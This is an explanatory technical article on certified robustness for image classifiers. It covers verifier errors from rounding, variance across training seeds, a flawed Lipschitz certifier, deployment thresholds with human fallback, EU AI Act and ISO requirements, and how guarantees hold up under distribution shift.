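Checking whether an altered image flips the classifier's answer can depend on rounding. In 2025, some altered images turned out to violate the property on one computer but not on another. Networks usually run on numbers with about seven significant digits. At that precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same terms in a different order and so get slightly different scores.

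Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking a flip. The table shows their counts of wrong answers in the main track. These may include reported flips that lacked a valid example.

| Program | Wrong, strict rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
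| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox samples inputs instead of proving anything, and its description calls its "no flip" answers unsound. NNV's errors are more surprising. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found flips in 29, so the two tools must disagree on at least 19 problems. Yet NNV had no recorded errors and ranked first under the strict rule, while with the tolerance it had 19 errors and ranked last. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these answers.

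Another set contained 50 problems with deliberately hidden flips. CORA wrongly reported 18 of them as robust and NeuralSAT 12, and both received points for these answers under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 flips, but its own team had proposed the set. One long-term goal of the organisers is to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

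A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

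| Dataset | ε (L∞) | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks averaged 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points, but the shares certified for the best and worst networks differed by up to 83 points. The accuracies could vary little because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set.

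The large spread on MNIST also depends on the choice of ε. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the average share of images certified falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 increase in ε. Two networks whose typical safe distances differ by 0.001 can therefore be about 30 points apart at ε = 0.007. Some of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify, since an image counts as uncertified if its verification reaches the time limit.

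Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so they consider such results unconvincing. But their networks were trained in the ordinary way, while the papers study methods designed to make networks certifiable, and results from those methods can vary much less. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals over six runs imply a standard deviation of about half a point or less. These intervals support the reported gain from 63.5% to 64.4% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but not the gain of 0.2 points at 8/255.

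An operator might train ten networks and deploy the most robust one. To test whether the same network would also do best on other images, Le and Cao compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. The weak correlation may be due to the small sample rather than the networks, because a certified share measured on 50 images has a standard error of up to 7 points, more than the usual spread between the Mars networks. Choosing the best network is legitimate, since a certificate applies to one particular network, but the operator needs to measure its certified share again on images that weren't used to choose it.

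### Comparing two published figures

A comparison of two figures is informative only if both use the same distance, ε and test images, with similar time limits for the verifier. Even then, chance can produce a difference. If a share p of n randomly chosen images is certified, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 60%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 2.2 with 500 and 4.9 with 100. If two papers use separate samples of the same size, their results have to differ by about 2.8 times the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is 1.4, 6 and 14 points for these three sample sizes. Testing both networks on the same images usually makes smaller differences meaningful, but results still vary between seeds.

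LipNeXt is among the 11 papers without confidence intervals. Its half-point lead over BRONet on ImageNet at 36/255 could disappear with another seed, but its eight-point lead over LiResNet at ε = 1 probably would not.

### When a Lipschitz estimate is too low

A certified result can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the program may compute the wrong number. Tobler and colleagues examined the program that Leino's group published for its networks with a "reject" output. The program needs an upper limit on how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs, but it estimates this limit by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so the estimate can be too low.

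Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with $M^T M v$, where M is the layer's matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is $\|Mv\| / \|v\|$, the stretch in the direction of v, which cannot exceed the largest stretch.

A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged stretches a vector by at most a factor of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates of this maximum are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), every estimate is 1. A threshold based on any of these estimates is too low, so it can certify images that are not robust.

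Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the maximum from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix itself:

$$M_{i+1} = M_i^T M_i, \qquad \text{largest stretch of } M_0 \;\le\; \big(\|M_n\|_F\big)^{1/2^n}$$

Here $\|M_n\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix, the bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, and all are safe to use.

### Flaws that an attacker can use

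The program from Leino's group also had three more specific flaws. First, it added a small constant to the length of v before rescaling v, to avoid dividing by zero. With very small weights, this made the estimated stretch far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left the network's answers essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58. Tobler's group found changes within that distance that flipped the class of 8,682 of the certified test images. The reported accuracy is itself suspicious, because a network that Leino's group had trained for robustness reached only 62.8% at this distance.

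The second flaw was that, when all classes had the same score, the program ignored every class except the predicted one and certified the image at any distance, although such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and Tobler's group found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third flaw was that extremely small weights made the computed Lipschitz constant round to zero, so the program certified everything.

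These flaws probably had little effect on the published accuracies. On three normally trained networks, the flawed program certified only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points more of the test images than a certifier with a verified implementation. The flaws become dangerous when someone else supplies the network or the images.

Other verifiers have rounding errors. Le and Cao cite a benchmark that tests for such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong.

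### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within ε of the original is classified differently. The program calculates with exact fractions, but to save time it cuts some intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound.

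Most of the computing time goes into the Lipschitz bounds, which are computed once per network. On a laptop, this took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight layers of 128 neurons, about 20 minutes for Fashion-MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Each image then takes about 8 milliseconds.

The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs. This is a serious restriction on CIFAR-10, where the network classified only 57.7% of clean images correctly. The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts and that the network's own calculations are exact. The deployed network rounds, so a very small gap remains between the proof and the running system.

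### A checklist

1. Distance and size: does the paper use L∞, L2 or another distance, and is ε as large as the changes the system will meet?
2. Pixel scale: do pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, or has the paper normalised them? Le and Cao normalised their images but do not state which scale ε refers to. If 0.007 applies to MNIST values divided by their usual standard deviation of 0.31, it is only about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1.
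3. Kind of promise: does the guarantee hold for every input, for one image, for most images or on average? Does it include a chance of error, and does the percentage count only correct labels?
4. Inputs covered: did the researchers use the whole test set, a random sample or the first few hundred images, and did they remove easy or hard cases?
5. Undecided cases: what was the time limit, how many images reached it, and what is the accuracy under attack on the same images?
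6. Seeds: is the figure an average over several training runs, with a confidence interval, or the result of one run that may have been the best?
7. Arithmetic: are the Lipschitz estimates true upper bounds, does the verifier allow for rounding, and has a second program confirmed the result?
8. Exact network: does the system run the same weights, number format and image preprocessing that the researchers certified? Retraining a layer or storing the weights with fewer digits creates a different network, which needs its own certificate.

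## Using a certified threshold in a deployed system

Once a threshold has passed these checks, an operator can set the system to answer when its confidence on an image is above the threshold, and otherwise to pass the image to a person or a slower method. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish this check on each image from two other things researchers call certification: training a network to limit its worst-case errors, and measuring certified accuracy on a test set. Neither of those determines whether the system should answer for a particular new image.

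The rule's usefulness depends on coverage, accuracy above the threshold, and perturbation size. Coverage determines how much work remains for the fallback, and accuracy above the threshold determines how many wrong answers go out without review. Changes within the perturbation size cannot flip an answer, but protecting against larger changes usually requires a higher threshold, which lowers coverage.

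### A hypothetical system with 10,000 images

Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 would classify 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly if it answered them all. Its margin threshold for L2 changes of up to ε is √2·ε. The counts below are invented.

| ε (L2) | Margin threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy of answers | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0 |
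| 36/255 | 0.20 | 8,400 | 420 | 95% | 1,600 |
| 72/255 | 0.40 | 6,500 | 130 | 98% | 3,500 |
| 108/255 | 0.60 | 4,000 | 40 | 99% | 6,000 |

Every wrong answer in the last three rows has a valid certificate. At a threshold of 0.40, no change of up to 72/255 can flip any of the 130 wrong answers, even to the correct class.

The table also shows that the share of reviews that catch an error falls quickly as the threshold rises. The network would have misclassified 580 of the 1,600 images with confidence below 0.20, so more than one review in three catches an error. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 adds 2,500 reviews and catches 90 more errors, about one for every 28 added reviews.

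Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of the deferred images, the whole system makes 500 errors at a threshold of 0.20, 305 at 0.40 and 340 at 0.60. The highest threshold gives the strongest guarantee against tampering but more errors overall than the middle one.

An operator also has to plan for attacks that cause deferrals. At a threshold of 0.20, only the 6,500 images with margins above 0.40 are certain to pass after a change of up to 36/255. The operator may therefore need enough staff for 3,500 reviews, although there are 1,600 on a normal day.

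In this example, accuracy rises with the threshold, but the operator should check this on labelled images. In the 84 runs of Kalita and Singh, the strictest setting, β = 1%, certified the fewest images, and the networks classified 97.7% of those correctly. At β = 10%, where the thresholds were lower, they classified 99.2% of the certified images correctly. One possible reason is that the strictest setting certified very few images in some runs, so a single confident mistake greatly reduced the accuracy.

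### Stable and wrong on retinal scans

Confident, stable mistakes were most common on OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans in four classes: choroidal neovascularization (abnormal blood vessels), diabetic macular edema (swelling), drusen (deposits under the retina) and normal. Kalita and Singh's seven networks classified only 57% to 66% of the test scans correctly, yet their predictions stayed the same under 91% to 94% of the six mild operations on average. The rotation left these scans unchanged, which slightly raises the stability figures.

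One of these networks, a ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 62.9% and a stability of 91.3%. Even if every flip had happened to a misclassified scan, those scans would still have kept their wrong label under about 77% of the operations.

Part of the explanation is that the classes were not equally common in training. Normal retinas made up 47.2% of the training scans and drusen 8.0%, while the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. A network trained in the usual way learns probabilities that reflect these frequencies:

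$$p(\text{class} \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{train}}(\text{class}) \cdot p(x \mid \text{class})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the class's share of the training data. If a scan fits "drusen" and "normal" equally well, the score for "normal" is still higher by ln(0.472/0.080), or 1.77. This difference comes entirely from the class frequencies, but it counts towards the margin and can put a wrong answer above a threshold. The ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other predictions.

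Kalita and Singh corrected for the change in class frequencies by adding $\ln(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ to each class's score, which raises "drusen" by 1.14 and lowers "normal" by 0.64. Over 33 runs with convolutional networks, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. They also measured the gap between accuracy and a consistency score that combines the stability of the label with that of the confidence. The correction reduced this gap from 0.264 to 0.162. An operator may not know the new class frequencies, and when Kalita and Singh estimated them from unlabelled scans, the gap shrank only to 0.224.

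The problem can also be created on purpose by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. A classifier trained this way recognised 9% of birds and cats, although its predictions for those images survived 82% of the operations. The gap grew from 0.060 to 0.175, and correcting for the frequencies reduced it to 0.083.

The cause of the rest of the gap on OCTMNIST is unclear. Features learned from ordinary photographs may suit retinal scans poorly, but a network trained only on the scans still had a gap of 0.206. An operator has reason to measure accuracy above the threshold separately for each class, because an average of 98% could hide a rare disease that the system misses nearly every time.

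### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues set out the main objections in their 2025 position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. One objection is to the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can do, because an attacker need not stay within the certified perturbation set.

Another objection, called the paradox of "detection without distinction", is that a manipulated image can pass the check just as a clean one can, as in the toy classifier example.

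Attacked images can pass a confidence threshold more easily than clean ones. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A randomly chosen attacked image had higher softmax confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. These networks had no certified threshold, and a threshold certified for changes of up to 8/255 would have had to exclude the successful attacks. But attacked images can also pass a certified threshold more easily than clean ones when the attacker's changes exceed the certified limit.

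A separate detector can help with such cases. The consistency score under the six operations distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 for changes of 2/255 and 0.73 for 8/255. Kalita and Singh then tried an attack designed to keep the prediction stable under those operations. At 4/255 the AUROC fell to 0.09, which means attacked images usually scored as more trustworthy than clean ones. However, only 6% of these attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98% without the stability requirement. They tested only one such attack, and a better design might evade the detector while still changing the prediction more often.

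Cullen's group also warn that certificates can help attackers. If a system reports that an image is certified up to a distance of 0.28, an attacker knows that smaller changes won't work and can start searching beyond that distance. An operator can keep the distance private, but anyone with a copy of the network can usually compute it.

Cullen and colleagues are also concerned that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than they get. They consider the absence of a certificate a more reliable signal than its presence. This fits the rule of deferring uncertified images, since a failed check is a good reason for caution even though a successful one doesn't establish where the image came from.

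### What certificates offer that attack tests cannot

Mangal and colleagues defended certificates two years before the position paper and addressed some of the same objections. They acknowledge that the usual threat model is too weak in one way, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong in another, because many attackers cannot set every pixel as they like. They still regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They add that nobody can formally define which images look alike to a person, so a proof needs a simpler measure of similarity.

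The main argument for certifying a network rather than testing it with attacks is that a sound certificate stays valid when stronger attacks are published. A stronger attack can lower the network's measured accuracy under attack even if the network has not changed.

The difference also matters for individual decisions. An operator could attack each incoming image and accept those on which the attack fails, but a different attack might still succeed. A certificate for the specific image rules this out up to ε, but the statistical thresholds from Blohm's group and from Kalita and Singh do not.

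Mangal and colleagues also argue that certified networks can, in theory, be as accurate on clean images as uncertified ones. If images of different classes are far enough apart, there is a classifier that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. No one has yet trained such a classifier for ImageNet. They concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and seldom use certified defences.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen's group object to treating a certificate as proof of security, and Mangal's group call one a minimum. A reasonable policy is to use certificates against small changes to an image and, for larger changes, rely on other measures such as controlling who can submit or alter image files.

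### What has to stay the same

Retraining a certified network obviously calls for a new certificate, but other changes are easier to overlook.

Preprocessing can change the measured size of a perturbation. The faint noise in Kalita and Singh's experiments moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.55 at its original size. Enlarging the image to 224 by 224 pixels for the network raises this distance to 2.6. For noise like this, an L2 radius of 0.14 at the network's input corresponds to about 0.03 on the original image. An operator who changes the resizing, cropping or pixel scale has to work out again which perturbations the guarantee covers.

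Another common adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax because networks are often overconfident. The predicted class stays the same, but a softmax threshold certified before scaling may no longer be valid. With two classes, a certified threshold of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.20. If the operator then sets T = 0.5, a margin of 1.10 is enough to reach a confidence of 0.9, so images with margins between 1.10 and 2.20 pass without a guarantee. With T = 2, the required margin rises to 4.39, which is safe but lowers coverage.

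For two classes, the operator can convert the threshold exactly:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For τ = 0.9 and T = 2, the new threshold is 0.75. With more than two classes, there is no exact conversion. The simplest solution is to compare the original confidence with the original threshold and show users the rescaled confidence.

Correcting for class frequencies adds a constant to each score, which does not affect how far the scores move when an image changes. A Lipschitz threshold therefore still works if the operator computes the margin from the corrected scores. Kalita and Singh's threshold also still works if the new images meet its conditions. Thresholds from VHAGaR or TwoSafe need a new proof because the correction moves the decision boundaries.

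Numerical precision is the hardest thing to keep fixed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a verifier's correct result for the mathematical network can be false for the deployed one. They manipulated MNIST networks so that the same weights could classify 98% of the digits correctly in one computing environment and almost none in another. The outcome could depend on the number format, the processor, the software library or the number of images processed at once. Each of the eight verifiers they tested wrongly certified at least two of the manipulated networks.

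An attacker deliberately built these networks. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so adding a small margin to the threshold seems sensible, although it proves nothing. An operator who gets a network from someone else has more reason to worry. Szász and colleagues expect that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the environment. One approach is to make the deployed calculation fully repeatable and have the verifier use the same order of operations, precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits.

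Calibrated thresholds have the advantage that the operator can calibrate them on the deployed system itself, so the measurements include its rounding and preprocessing. The guarantee then holds as long as neither changes.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make them robust. Such a plan could include passing uncertain images to a person.

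The article explicitly mentions adversarial examples and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. It does not set a perturbation size or minimum certified accuracy, or require a formal proof. It also does not mention coverage, so a provider that states an accuracy of 98% for the images its system answers should ideally also state that the system answers only 65% of all images.

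These rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law presumes that systems meeting the harmonised European standards comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists it with the date January 2027.

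The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It states that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it requires formal analysis, and it presents formal methods as a complement to other tests.

For classification, the standard recommends a stability criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the output stays the same over a defined set of inputs. Its user must specify at least the inputs, the outputs and the property they expect to hold. A certified threshold fits this format well because its definition states all three.

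ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A developer can follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 to produce a formal proof, but neither the standard nor Article 15 requires every provider of an image classifier to have one.

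## What happens to each guarantee when the images change

A distribution shift occurs when the images met in use differ from those used for testing or calibration, for example when an operator calibrates a system on clear daylight photographs and then runs it in fog, in winter or with a cheaper camera. Proofs for every input and certificates for a single image stay valid under such a shift, because they do not depend on where the images come from. Thresholds estimated from a sample or set by calibration lose their guarantee, because it holds only if the images in use come from the same source as the test or calibration images.

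A guarantee that stays valid after a shift may still be of little use, because the system may reject nearly all the new images or accept many that it misclassifies.

### Natural changes are much larger than certified ones

One might hope that the perturbation set already covers sensor noise or a change in the light. For L2 certificates it rarely does. Suppose random noise with standard deviation s changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently. The squared changes average s², so the noisy image lies at an L2 distance of about

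$$\sqrt{3072}\; s \approx 55\,s$$

from the original. Clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 makes this slightly smaller.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L2 distance | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, s = 0.01 (one of Kalita and Singh's mild operations) | 0.55 | 4 |
| Noise, s = 8/256 (added to the samples of Blohm's group) | 1.7 | 12 |
| Every value raised by 0.05 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Noise, s = 0.1 | 5.5 | 39 |

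To stay within a radius of 36/255, s would have to be below 0.0026, about two thirds of one intensity level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Even a radius of 1, which is large by published standards, allows noise of less than five levels.

Random noise beyond the certified radius is often harmless. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labels many images correctly by voting on noisy copies at a distance of about 14 from the image, but with the standard sample it can certify a radius of at most 0.95. The certified radius is much smaller because it has to cover the worst direction of change, and random noise is almost never in that direction. Fog and changes in brightness are less likely to be harmless, because they alter whole regions of the image together, and training on random noise does not prepare a network for them.

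The guarantee for a clean photograph does not cover its corrupted version. The corrupted photograph counts as a new image with its own confidence, and it gets its own certificate if that confidence passes the threshold.

### A proof for every input

The thresholds from VHAGaR, TwoSafe and Lipschitz networks cover a foggy photograph like any other input, even if the network misclassifies it. For VHAGaR and TwoSafe, the operator only has to make sure that a new camera or preprocessing step keeps values within the input range for which the threshold was proved.

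The proof does not establish how many of the new images pass the threshold or how many of those the network classifies correctly. Some corruptions mainly lower the margins, so the system defers more images. Others reduce accuracy but leave confidence high.

Kalita and Singh measured the second effect on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. They tested 14 networks trained conventionally on CIFAR-10. Under the four types of noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. With that gap, a network that is 90% confident on average would be right about half the time. None of these networks had a certified threshold, but one would not have corrected the overconfidence.

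The confidence also became less useful for finding errors. Softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.92 on clean images and 0.84 over all the corruptions. Under noise, the logit margin reached only 0.75, while a check that compares the predictions before and after blurring the image reached 0.88. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

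An operator who wants to combine such checks with the confidence needs labelled images with the right kind of corruption. On noisy images, the combination improved the AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted it on the same type of noise and by 0.07 when the training data included other types of noise. The gain almost disappeared when they fitted it only on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

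### A certificate for one image

With randomized smoothing, a certificate for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image, but its radius may be smaller. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C with smoothed classifiers trained in three ways.

The study sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as noise and JPEG compression, vary from pixel to pixel. Low-frequency ones, such as fog, frost and brightness, change large areas at once, and most kinds of blur fall in between. The average certified radius fell by up to 56% on the mid- and low-frequency corruptions.

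This average counts a misclassified image as having a radius of zero, so the fall reflects both misclassified images and smaller radii for correctly classified ones. The images were apparently not too hard to classify, because networks trained for robustness without certificates remained accurate on them.

Sun's group also added single-frequency wave patterns, each with an L2 norm of 4, to clean images. The average certified radius was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with all three training methods, but it stayed high for high frequencies. This fits the training of smoothed classifiers, which adds noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

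Sun and colleagues concluded that certified networks were not ready for use in the real world. This is a fair warning about how often a smoothed classifier gives a correct answer with a useful radius, but the certificates it issues for foggy images are still sound. To address the problem, they varied the training images across all frequencies and trained the network to give consistent predictions on the variants. This raised certified robustness by an average of 18.3% on benchmarks of shifted CIFAR-10 images. They also found that the ranking of training methods changed between benchmarks, because each benchmark emphasises certain frequencies.

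### A threshold from a random sample

Blohm and colleagues guarantee that the share of confident images that are fragile is below ν/p_min, where ν is the share of fragile images that the sample may miss and p_min is the smallest coverage for which the bound holds. Their theorem on distribution shift extends this guarantee to a new source of images using the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of images. Λ is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no images in common.

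The proof changes both parts of the fraction:

1. If a kind of counterexample makes up at least ν + Λ of the new source, it makes up at least ν of the old one, and the sample would almost certainly contain it. If the sample contains none, the share in the new source is below ν + Λ.
2. If at least a share p_min of the old images reaches the threshold, at least p_min − Λ of the new ones do.

With the same probability as before, this gives

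$$\Pr\big(\text{a change smaller than the mapped distance flips } X \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \tau\big) \;<\; \frac{\nu+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

for a random image X from the new source. The bound reaches 100%, and so no longer excludes anything, at Λ = (p_min − ν)/2. That is about 0.005 in the stricter published setting and 0.024 in the looser one.

| Λ | Stricter setting, p_min = 1% | Looser setting, p_min = 5% | Stricter ν, p_min = 40% |
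|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 0.025% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.005 | No guarantee | 17% | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | No guarantee | 75% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 33% |

If the sample contains no fog, and in use one photograph in 200 is foggy while the rest are as before, Λ is 0.005 and the guarantee from almost a million images no longer holds. The guarantee for the looser setting stops holding once about one photograph in 42 is foggy.

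The last column uses the same million images but covers only thresholds that at least 40% of them pass. This makes the bound far less sensitive to a shift, because a few unfamiliar images make up a smaller share of a larger accepted group. An operator who expects some shift therefore has a reason to choose a lower threshold, even though it protects against smaller changes.

The theorem is also about twice as strict as it needs to be. It subtracts Λ from the coverage, as if the shift removed confident images while also adding fragile ones. But a fragile image is a counterexample only if it is confident, so adding one also raises the coverage. In the worst case, a share Λ of the images changes from confident and robust to confident and fragile, which leaves the coverage unchanged. The bound is then (ν + Λ)/p_min, which reaches 100% at Λ = 0.0099 in the stricter setting and 0.0475 in the looser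 one.

Neither version helps with a corruption that affects every image. If all the new photographs are foggy and none of the old ones were, Λ is 1. However, the proof depends only on each image's confidence and its distance to the nearest flip. If a camera prints a small logo in the corner of every photograph, every image is new, but the guarantee carries over if the classifier ignores the logo, because those two numbers stay the same.

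Checking this requires about 106,000 new images under the standard error bound, just to compare the confidences to within 0.005 with 99% certainty. This is more than three times the sample for the looser setting, so an operator with that many new images could instead measure their distances and build a new map.

### A calibrated threshold

The no-flip certificate from Kalita and Singh requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images. They warn that the threshold may be too low if the image distribution shifts, because the six operations may change the new images' scores more than they changed those of the calibration images.

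Total variation distance gives a simple bound here too. For any fixed calibration set, the probability that a new image's scores move further than the threshold allows can rise by at most Λ. On average over calibration sets, therefore,

$$\Pr(\text{the image is certified and some operation flips it}) \;\le\; \beta + \Lambda$$

A Λ of 0.01 raises a permitted rate of 5% to 6%. This effect looks much smaller than the one on Blohm's bound only because the rate refers to all images. The operator still has to divide by coverage, but can measure coverage on the new images without labels or altered copies.

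With ProxC, a low-compute substitute for smoothing from Zargarbashi's group, an attacker can magnify the effect of a shift. When the permitted false approval rate is 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, calibration keeps the rate before an attack to 2.7%. If Λ is 0.01, this rises to 3.7%, and the worst attack within r can then raise it to 6.6%.

These bounds give no guarantee for a corruption that affects every image, so the only evidence comes from tests. Kalita and Singh set thresholds on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to corrupted versions, which they apparently made themselves using six corruptions at five strengths. The certificate passed 0.02% to 0.8% of the corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean images in the same runs, and none of the certified images flipped.

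So the threshold was conservative, probably because the corruptions reduced the margins. But finding no flips is weak evidence when at most eight images in 1,000 pass the threshold. A system using it would have answered almost nothing, which is safe if the fallback can handle nearly all the traffic.

### Noticing a shift and repairing the threshold

A fall in coverage is the easiest warning to check for, but an operator can also look at the confidences. In one test, Kalita and Singh set the trigger level of an alarm based on softmax confidence using some corruptions, then tested the alarm on others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on shifted and unshifted data, was 94%. The same alarm based on their consistency score reached 72%.

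Confidence can also give a rough estimate of accuracy on new, unlabeled images. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of clean images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on those images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Using the average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.1 points.

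The most detailed recent test of repairs concerns text. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify that at least a chosen share of the answers a system gives are correct. In their experiments on shift, a classifier sorts users' requests to a digital assistant by intent, using the CLINC dataset and a target of 90% correct answers. The researchers either raised to 30% the share of requests that fit none of the known intents or turned some of the confident correct answers into errors.

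| Change | Response | Correct answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Reweight the old data with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Confident answers turn wrong, severity 5% | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
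| Confident answers turn wrong, severity 10% | Recalibrate with new labels | Nothing certified | 0% |

Reweighting makes old examples count more or less so that their mix matches the new one. It restored the target when the researchers knew the proportions, but not when they estimated them. Reweighting cannot help with the second change, because the requests look the same as before and, without new labels, nobody can tell that the answers have become wrong.

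The monitoring was also slow. With labels for 5% of the requests, it detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Certification can also require many new labels. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, Priye and colleagues need 179 accepted and labelled examples for an 80% chance of certifying the 90% target for one group. To certify 50 groups at once, they need 450 examples in each group. If the true error is 9%, they need 13,407 in each group, because 9% is so close to the 10% limit.

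Repairing a threshold against flips is easier because it needs no labels. After a change of camera, an operator could collect a few hundred to a thousand new images and recalibrate the threshold from Kalita and Singh or the one from Zargarbashi's group. The guarantee then holds on average for the new camera, as it did for the old one. It does not cover images accepted before the recalibration, and the operator still needs labels to check whether the accepted answers are correct.

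### Does robustness to small changes carry over?

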